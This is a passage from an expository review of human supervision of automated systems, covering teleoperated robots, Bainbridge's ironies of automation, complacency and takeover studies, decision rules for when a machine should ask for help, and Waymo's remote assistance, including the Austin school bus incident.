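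Nguyen and colleagues may also overstate how useful confidence is. They excluded anyone who gave the same rating in over 95 of the 100 trials, whose ratings would have told a partner almost nothing. Their 3,160 pairs came from only 80 people, each of whom appears in 79 pairs, so the very small p-values exaggerate how certain the results are. Choosing the more responsive robot is also a simpler judgement than deciding whether an autonomous robot needs help.

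A robot could ask for help when people can't tell that it needs them. At the end of the tunnel experiment, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two expressed no preference. Most preferred the robot to start the exchange. This preference seemed strongest among novices, while experienced people were more willing to decide for themselves, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

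### What practice and training can change

People can learn the physical side of intervening fairly quickly. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) tested people who took remote control of a robot arm in an automated laboratory to line up two markers. They succeeded less than half the time in their first two attempts. Most failures came from stretching the arm too far or moving it into a position where its joints could no longer produce the required motion. The participants had been concentrating on speed and avoiding collisions instead of these risks. Between the third and sixth attempts, they began to recognise the risks, slowed down and succeeded more often.

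The arm's path was 218 millimetres shorter on average when operators saw a suggested route. But the guided attempts always came after the unguided ones, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Skill at the underlying job doesn't replace practice with the machine. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), nine surgeons and residents and seven novices moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. The surgeons and residents didn't improve by hand over four trials, as expected of people who had already mastered the tool. With the robot, they improved as fast as the novices, and neither group had levelled off by the end. Similarly, an experienced firefighter may know where survivors are likely to be but not when a stuck search robot is about to free itself.

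#### Learning from what would have happened

Motor skills improve with repetition because operators can see the arm miss the marker. A supervisor who takes over from a robot gets no such signal. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), a very small pilot study, found that operators who received an automatic assessment after each attempt reduced their errors more steadily than those who didn't. It attributes this to novices' trouble diagnosing their own mistakes. The study tested manual control, and the problem is probably worse in supervision, where the mistake may be intervening at all.

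The two field operators got this feedback almost by accident. Each supervised a course and then watched the robots explore it alone, which showed him roughly what difference his interventions had made. Both came away more impressed with the robots, and one recommended that new operators start by watching autonomous runs. This takes little effort and seems sensible, but a trainee who sees only successful missions may learn to trust the robots everywhere, including at the next narrow gap. A trainee would learn more from watching both Missions 6 and 12 than from either alone, because the robots got stuck in one and needed no help in the other. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* recorded only what the operators said they would do in future, so it doesn't show that watching improved their later interventions.

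#### Making the job easier instead

Designers can also reduce the skill the job requires. In *SPOT* (2026), three experienced people and seven novices controlled a humanoid robot through a new interface and two alternatives. When the robot unexpectedly dropped an object, novices using the new interface recovered it in 21.3 seconds on average, the same time experienced people needed with the better alternative. The new interface also cut experienced people's time to 16 seconds, so the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. All participants controlled the robot manually, and a clearer view may help less with the decision to leave it alone.

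Another option is to give novices a different part of the work. In *I call shotgun!*, an older study, more than 100 novices used a real robot to search for objects. They did better helping the robot drive than driving with its help. The people who did best concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. The study didn't test the robot alone, so the value of those directions is unknown. Still, it suggests that someone who can't yet judge a robot's driving may be useful for recognising what the robot has found.

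#### Experienced users of software agents

Software agents now provide much larger records of how supervision changes with experience. The AI company Anthropic analysed how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, especially when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

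This resembles the shift the field operators described, from close management to intervening for a reason. But experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, the agent itself improved over the period, and people who had bad results probably quit before they became experienced. The usage data also don't show whether the interruptions improved the programs, or how many mistakes went unnoticed in sessions where nobody approved the steps.

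## Why needed interventions come late or not at all

To correct a failing system, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide to step in, and act in time. Even a skilled supervisor can't do this without completing every step.

Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of failures and understands 80% of the ones they notice. They decide to act on 90% of those, and 80% of their actions work and come in time. The chance of a rescue is then

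0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

Almost half of the failures go uncorrected, even though the supervisor does reasonably well at every step. The share of the machine's errors that the supervisor repairs, here slightly more than half, is hc in the break-even rule.

Improving one step can weaken another. An alarm might raise the chance of noticing a failure to 100%, but if a dozen other lights also flash, the supervisor may understand only 60% of the failures. The chance of a rescue then falls to about 43%. The steps also share the available time. A supervisor who has 15 seconds and needs 10 of them to notice the problem has five left for the other steps.

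### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that better automation can weaken several of these steps at once. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. She began by arguing that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest, often including the hardest tasks, to the operator.

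The next premise is that operators lose practice as machines become more reliable. If a machine fails once every 100 hours, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year handles 16 failures a year. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the same operator handles about one failure every six years.

Bainbridge describes how operators lose manual control skills without practice. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result.

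Operators who aren't in control also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time for this. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant is behaving unusually, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

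A company might therefore ask operators only to monitor the machine and call an expert if it fails. But the expert will be out of practice too, and research on vigilance suggests that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. So an alarm has to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Having operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

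The last premise concerns the machine's decisions. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail over the computer's when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task. That is too strong for supervisors who have information the computer doesn't, because they can reject a route without redoing the calculation.

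Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need manual intervention. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a much later review, calls this problem the "automation conundrum".

Better automation can make the whole system safer even if the supervisor, with less practice, rescues a smaller share of failures. Suppose a machine fails in 100 of 10,000 missions and its supervisor rescues 52 of those, which leaves 48 failed missions. A better machine fails in only 10, and its out-of-practice supervisor rescues two, which leaves eight. A company that expected the supervisor to keep rescuing about half would have planned for only five failed missions.

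### Experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check automation too little when its behaviour is predictable. Across two experiments, a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulator in which software watched for system faults. They had to catch the faults it missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail. The 24 participants steered a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while the software monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every 10-minute block. For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between the two.

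When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had 10 seconds to spot the drifting gauge and press a key before the system reset it, so someone who missed a fault could easily remain unaware of it.

The groups did not differ clearly in the first 10 minutes. After 40 minutes, people whose software alternated in reliability were catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while the constant-reliability group still caught few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's fault detection for both groups. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

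People in the constant group did about equally badly with the better and the worse software. This is surprising, because someone whose software misses seven faults every 10 minutes has little reason to trust it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of automation early if its behaviour never changes. But each version of the constant software had only about six users, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of reliability.

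In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they detected faults very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and the problem in the first experiment was how people divided their attention. The researchers had told participants in that experiment to concentrate on the two manual tasks, which may explain some of the neglect, but it can't explain the difference between the groups because everyone got the same instructions.

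This good performance is consistent with Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because a display with 16 faults in 10 minutes gives people far more to respond to than one on which almost nothing happens.

Making machines less reliable just to keep people alert would also be a mistake. The alternating software caught 72% of faults on average, and a person who caught 80% of the rest would bring the total to about 94%. Software that caught 95% would do better even if the person caught nothing. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose designers deliberately made it fail more often.

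### More automation and worse recovery

If people pay less attention to what a machine does for them, giving the machine more of the work should make its failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch.

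"DOA" stands for degree of automation. The meta-analysis divides a task into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of these stages or needs less human involvement within one.

The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated a correlation from −1 to +1, where a positive value means that more automation went with better performance or awareness.

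| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the trade-off, but they show only how consistently performance rose or fell, not how much worse people became at recovering. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that it got worse with more automation.

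The trade-off looked strongest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In these, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. But the results for individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from members of the same research group, so the evidence for a general design rule is thin.

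#### Whether the effect holds for professionals

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may be useful for simple work but doubt that it applies to complex workplaces. When they looked only at the experiments with air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel, they found little sign of a consistent effect.

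However, only one of those experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed the main task after the automation broke down, and it found no effect. Evidence for the trade-off among professionals is therefore lacking largely because few experiments have tested for it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out procedures with the help of software that automated the work to varying degrees. More automation improved situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and made no clear difference to workload or to how well the crews handled failures.

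Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software that helped the crews kept working, and more help from working software could well make a valve failure easier to handle. Testing the lumberjack effect would have required the software itself to stop working or give wrong instructions.

They also object to the study's measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had few crews and didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them less involved.

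The first objection seems the most serious, because it means the study didn't test recovery from failed automation. But even if the study was a poor test of the effect, that doesn't show that the effect occurs among professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

Other studies with realistic tasks partly support the idea. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant led to good performance and a lower workload but reduced operators' situation awareness. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts in a complex simulation with three levels of automation and report that their results confirm some of the laboratory findings. Lower awareness makes a poor recovery more likely, but only a test in which the automation fails can show whether recovery suffers.

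### How a suggestion can mislead

A machine can also lead its supervisor to misunderstand a problem they would otherwise have solved. In flight-planning experiments by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), airline pilots chose routes around bad weather with tools that differed in how much of the planning the computer did. The computer's suggestions could draw pilots towards a poor route, even though the pilots could have looked for a better one.

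A suggestion changes the question a person is trying to answer. A pilot with a blank map has to work out which routes are possible and what could go wrong with each, but a pilot who is shown a finished route may only check whether it looks acceptable. If the computer's route doesn't account for the chance that a storm will spread, it may still pass that check, because nothing on the screen prompts the pilot to think about the storm.

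Chen and colleagues describe a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid helped people diagnose and manage faults. The aid improved performance overall, but about half of the participants followed its advice when its diagnosis was wrong. In the rescue example, if the chance of understanding the problem fell from 80% to 50%, the chance of a rescue would fall from 52% to about 32%.

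The wrong diagnosis was an error of analysis, so leaving the choice of action to a person would not have solved the problem. Someone who believes the wrong diagnosis will probably choose the wrong action. Having people record their own diagnosis before they see the computer's might help more, at least when there is time. They could still change their minds, but a disagreement would give them a reason to look again.

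### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers often have only seconds to complete every step of a rescue. Some automated cars drive themselves under certain conditions but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 systematic review, reports mean takeover times of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 cases from the research literature, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and averaged 1.14 seconds.

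The manufacturers' drivers may have been faster because their job was to watch the car. But takeover times in the literature vary so widely that no single figure can describe a typical takeover. According to the review, studies differ in conditions such as the driver's age, what else the driver is doing, the traffic, the urgency of the situation and the type of warning.

An average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and the warning matters most for them. If nine drivers each take over in 2 seconds and a tenth driver needs 9.2 seconds, the average is 2.72 seconds. A 7-second warning would be long enough for the first nine but too short for the tenth.

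Researchers disagree about how much warning drivers need. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, a 2025 study, describes a debate over whether the warning should be 5 or 6 seconds or 7 or 8 seconds, and uses 7 seconds in its own experiment. Real cars may give far less. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study that tested two real vehicles, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

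At 100 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in 0.56 seconds. Drivers in the literature need 2.72 seconds on average to take over, almost five times as long. The vehicle study describes this average as roughly the minimum for a safe takeover, but many drivers will need more time. The tests involved only two cars, in situations chosen to push them to their limits, so they don't show how often other cars warn this late.

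#### What slows drivers down

Looking away from the road is an obvious cause of late intervention, but it is less clear how much automation makes drivers look away. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings were mixed. For example, some studies had found that drivers looked away much more when the automation was on, while others had not.

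A driver can also look at the road without taking it in. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares losing track of an automated system to mind wandering during reading, which reduces comprehension. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could therefore miss this kind of inattention.

Drivers differ in how well they handle takeovers. *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 study of collisions during takeovers, found that working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, mattered most. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience came next. Drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, were more likely to crash.

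Supervisors may miss the chance to intervene because they wait too long. Patience helped expert robot operators, and it does little harm when a robot has stopped in a tunnel, but a driver who waits may lose the only chance to avoid an obstacle.

#### When taking over makes things worse

Taking over does more harm than good if the car was more likely to avoid a crash by itself. Suppose a car misjudges a bend and, left to correct itself, has a 10% chance of crashing. An alert driver who takes over lowers that chance to 2%, but a startled driver who turns the wheel too far raises it to 20%, even though both noticed the problem and reacted in time.

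A driver who hasn't been steering is in a similar position to Bainbridge's unpractised plant operator. The driver doesn't know how the car will respond at that moment, and may overcorrect and then have to correct again. Judged by reaction time alone, this driver would look successful. Identifying such harmful takeovers requires a counterfactual simulation like the one Waymo's engineers use.

If the car can't handle the situation at all, even a clumsy takeover may be better than none. But when the car can slow down and stop safely, the driver's intervention helps only if it is better than a safe stop.

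### What might help

#### Alerts and clearer displays

Alarms mainly help people notice a problem. Bainbridge thought they were essential for rare faults that need a quick response, and that further alarms might be needed to show when the first ones had failed. But she warned that many flashing red lights would confuse operators, and recommended software that helps them work out what the alarms mean.

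She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the controller can no longer compensate and the situation is out of control. An alarm for unusual effort by the controller would warn the operator earlier than one that monitors only the output.

Displays can also show what the automation is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. According to slides from a talk hosted by NASA, this could improve people's response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation. The evidence is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. A third experiment, with automation that carried out whole procedures, did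 not reproduce the benefit.

Robots and software agents that carry out long plans may have more in common with the third experiment. A display can easily show that a pump is running at 80% of its capacity. A plan with twenty steps takes longer to read, because the supervisor needs to know what comes next and what would make the system change course.

#### Practice and a share of the work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can include rare faults, but only those that someone has thought of. She therefore recommended training people in general strategies for solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault.

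In another experiment from the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, had one task automated for 10 minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. Their performance did not get measurably worse when they returned to manual control. This shows that short periods of automation need not harm later manual performance, but 10 minutes is too short to test for skill loss that develops over months.

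Staying in practice also doesn't guarantee that people will notice a failure. The researchers occasionally made the software behave oddly while a task was automated. Participants later reported only 50% of these oddities in the steering task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. They may have noticed others but forgotten them, since the researchers did not ask after every block.

People may stay more alert if they keep part of the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets and either fired the weapon itself or left that to the pilot. Pilots who kept control of the weapon responded faster in a separate monitoring task. This suggests they were more alert in general, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed if the computer had identified the wrong target. In the experiment with unmanned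 combat aircraft described earlier, operators had a similar role and still began to approve proposals automatically.

#### Feeling the machine's commands

People who control a machine by hand know what command they just gave it, while a supervisor usually sees only the result. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested whether a joystick that moves with the machine's commands could give supervisors the same information. The supervisor rests a hand on the joystick and feels each command without steering.

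The command can reveal what the machine is trying to do before its movement does. Suppose a controller steers a cursor towards a moving target. Ignoring its reaction delay, its command is

u = K(r − y)

where r is the target's position, y is the cursor's position, and K is how strongly the controller responds to the gap between them. Someone who knows u can work out where the target is:

r = y + u ÷ K

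Someone who sees only the cursor has to assume the target is close to it. In a simulation that included the delay, using the command reduced the average error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

In the experiment, ten people watched a cursor and three moving targets and had to say which target the cursor was following. A human operator controlled the cursor in place of a machine.

| What the supervisor could use | Time with the right target selected | Average delay after a switch |
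|---|---|---|
| The screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| The screen and the sight of the moving joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| The screen and the feel of the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only clear difference in accuracy was between feeling the joystick and seeing it move. Participants had practised feeling the joystick move but not watching it, which may have favoured touch. But the operator followed the targets less accurately when the two joysticks were connected, which probably made the task harder than it was with the screen only. Touch could therefore have a larger benefit over the screen alone than these figures suggest, or no benefit.

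The experiment tested whether people understood what the operator was doing, but they never had to decide whether to intervene or take control. A supervisor with four robots would also need a way to choose which robot's commands to feel through the joystick, and would learn nothing about the other three from it.

A display helps only if the person has time to use it. Bainbridge thought frequent practice could prepare operators to respond almost automatically to some fast failures, which would give them time to think. She argued that the machine must respond by itself to failures that develop within seconds and without warning. In her view, if engineers can't make it do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. The same reasoning applies to a car that gives its driver half a second to take over.

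## Help the machine asks for and help it does not ask for

When a machine asks for help, its supervisor doesn't have to spot the problem. Most people in the tunnel experiment preferred a robot that asks, and driverless cars and software agents now do so routinely. A request can come while there is still time to act, whereas a person who is only watching may notice the problem too late. But the machine asks only if it detects that it may be wrong, and asking helps only if the person gives a good answer.

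A machine can request help, for example by asking which of two tunnels is open. A person can also step in without being asked, for example to stop a robot that is about to fall down a shaft.

A human's answer is a required input only if the machine can't proceed without it. If the machine has a fallback, such as pulling over or following its own best guess, an answer that changes what it does is an intervention.

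### When a machine should ask

A machine should ask for help when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the delay and of the person's attention:

pcL − (1 − p)dL > K

- p is the chance that the machine's planned action is wrong.
- c is the chance that an answer corrects a wrong plan.
- d is the chance that an answer spoils a right plan.
- L is the loss from a wrong action.
- K is the cost of the delay and of the person's attention.

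Suppose a wrong action loses 100 points and asking a person for help loses 5. The person corrects 90% of wrong plans and spoils 2% of right ones. If the machine's plan has a 20% chance of being wrong, the person's help saves 18 − 1.6 = 16.4 points on average, which is more than the 5 lost by asking, so the machine should ask. At 5%, help saves only 2.6 points, so the machine should carry on. The two options are equal at about 7.6%. If a wrong action loses 1,000 points, that threshold falls to 2.7%.

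*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft system that follows a rough version of this rule when it browses the web and writes code for a user. Developers label each type of action by whether the user could undo it. The system always requests approval for irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, and never for harmless ones, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate AI model decides whether to ask. The labels depend mainly on L, so even an agent that is almost certainly right has to ask before an irreversible step.

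Twelve people tried the system for an hour. Several saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments. Some wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred getting several questions at once. Grouping questions lowers K because one interruption covers them all.

The person's accuracy also changes with the conditions. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018) proposes a controller that divides tasks between a machine and its supervisor using a model of how well the supervisor is deciding. In the model, a person weighs several clues, and the gain determines how strongly the most reliable clue dominates. With two clues of reliability 0.9 and 0.6, a gain of 1 gives them weights of 57% and 43%, while a gain of 10 gives 95% and 5%. A high gain represents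 the way people short of time tend to rely on a few clues. The proposal is theoretical, but it suggests that designers shouldn't assume a hurried supervisor will answer as well as one with more time.

### Errors the machine doesn't detect

The machine has to estimate p, and the rule fails if that estimate is badly wrong. In the example, if a plan has a 50% chance of being wrong but the machine estimates 2%, it carries on without asking, although asking would have gained a net 39 points.

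*Magentic-UI* illustrates how much agents rely on feedback from the task to recognize that they need help. In one set of browser puzzles, the page shows the agents a password once they solve the puzzle, so they can tell when they haven't finished. They made a new plan in 52.9% of these tasks, roughly the share that they failed. GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files or code, gives no such signal. The agents answered only 30.3% of 162 GAIA questions correctly on their own, but they asked for help in at most 10% of tasks when a simulated user was available. They asked so rarely partly because the developers had told them to do their best before asking.

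A long run time can be a crude sign that an agent is failing. On another set of web tasks, the agents took a median of 114 seconds when they succeeded and 237 seconds when they failed. A designer could make an agent ask for help after three minutes, but this would interrupt some tasks that were going well and miss any wrong answer that came sooner.

A machine can't ask for help with an error it doesn't detect, so someone usually has to be watching to correct it. Watching wasn't always enough in the *Magentic-UI* user study, where one participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway.

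### Wrong answers to good questions

The rule also fails if the person answers badly. If the supervisor in the example spoils 10% of right plans instead of 2%, asking about a plan with a 5% chance of being wrong loses 5 points, even if asking takes no time or effort. The machine should then ask only if that chance is above 10%, and the threshold should be higher if asking does take time or effort.

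Machines can guard against bad answers by rejecting those that conflict with their own evidence. But machines such as driverless cars ask for help mainly when that evidence is unclear, which is when they are least able to detect a bad answer.

### Who controls a car that asks for help

Remote assistance is advice or instructions given from a distance to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes it as an exchange of questions and answers. For example, a car that meets unusually arranged traffic cones may ask which lane they close. A remote human agent can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D view of what the car has detected. The agent can then confirm that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or suggest a path.

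The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and the situation may clear up before anyone answers. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance. When advice arrives, the software decides whether to follow it.

Other companies explained their arrangements in replies to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven of them in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the system for Aurora's driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, summarises the replies of all seven companies, including Tesla.

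| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a lane or path | Can reject the advice or stop |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Follows advice only if it finds a safe way to do so, and makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Can reject, adjust or delay the suggestion |
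| Tesla | Give guidance, or drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph | Gives up control while a person drives it remotely |

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a special US team at Waymo, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car. Waymo maintains that its other remote staff never steer or drive.

#### Many cars for each person

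Remote agents can serve large fleets because they don't watch each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, far more than the three to five robots that one operator can handle in most of the studies described earlier. The agents respond only to requests, so a car that doesn't detect its own mistake will normally get no help from them.

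Staffing also limits how much help the cars can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could give each ride at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on average. That time could go to one or more exchanges on every ride, or to much longer exchanges on a few rides.

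Such a system relies on cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, say the cars stopped because the missing lights confused them, but don't mention remote requests. Such an event could also overwhelm the remote staff. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all.

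When a car has stopped to request help, communication delay probably matters less than the time the agent takes to look and decide, which will usually be much longer. Markey's office found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, and criticised the variation. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could matter when a person is driving it remotely.

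### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of harmful remote assistance involves a car that had stopped correctly in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the incident.

A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no collision.

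By the rule for asking, the car was right to ask, but the answer it got was wrong. Waiting would have done little harm, while a wrong "No" could have put a child in danger.

Whether the car would have stayed put without the answer is less certain. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall over a software fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) explains that the fault could make cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then continue. Waymo had updated the software by 17 November, but the car in Austin might still have moved off by itself. If it could not have moved without an answer, the "No" was a faulty required input, not a harmful intervention. Either way, the person gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

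#### Why the car didn't reject the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and the case does show that the protection can fail. A car can easily reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but in Austin the car could not recognise the advice as dangerous without the fact it had asked about.

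Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. However, a median doesn't rule out a much longer delay in one case.

A safer design could let the car accept one agent's "Yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "No", because a wrong "Yes" leaves the car waiting for a while, whereas a wrong "No" sends it past children boarding a bus. If each agent wrongly says "No" in one of 100 such cases and their mistakes are independent, both will do so in one of 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake.

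#### What the other bus incidents show

Austin's school district had reported about two dozen similar violations by January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four occurred after the November software update. The NTSB describes the role of remote staff only in the 12 January incident, so we can't attribute the other cases to wrong answers from those staff.

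In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. The period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it, so this doesn't show that the fix made the cars worse. Investigators will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If they find more wrong answers among those causes, improving the car's own driving will solve only part of the problem.

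#### When people helped after an incident

Remote staff can also help after something has gone wrong. After a Waymo car hit a pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to another preliminary NTSB account reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Sometimes the person who can help is beside the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car after a shooting in Austin. He got into it after about 30 seconds. With Waymo's staff advising him, he took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a nearby garage. According to Waymo, the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The intervention worked, but even a short delay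 can do harm in an emergency.

### What request rates can show

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help. May Mobility argued that such figures could mislead because companies don't define them the same way and the technology changes quickly. Both points are fair, but a common definition would solve the first, and a company could solve the second by publishing the figure regularly.

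Even a well-defined request rate would be a poor measure of value. A car may rarely ask for help because it drives well or because it fails to detect its mistakes. Suppose that in every 1,000 miles, one fleet asks for help ten times and makes one serious mistake, while another asks twice and makes three. The second fleet has the lower request rate, but it drives worse and requests help less reliably when it needs it.

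Markey also asked what proportion of requests led to input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would be more useful because it leaves out answers that merely confirmed the plan, but it would still count the "No" in Austin as a successful exchange, since the car received an answer and drove on. To measure the value of remote assistance, a company would also need to record what the car would otherwise have done, how each case ended, and which mistakes happened without a request.

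If a company reports how often its vehicles request help and how long each request takes, readers can estimate how much human time the fleet needs. That time affects costs and the risk of overload, whether or not the answers improve the driving.

### Software agents with a user who can correct them

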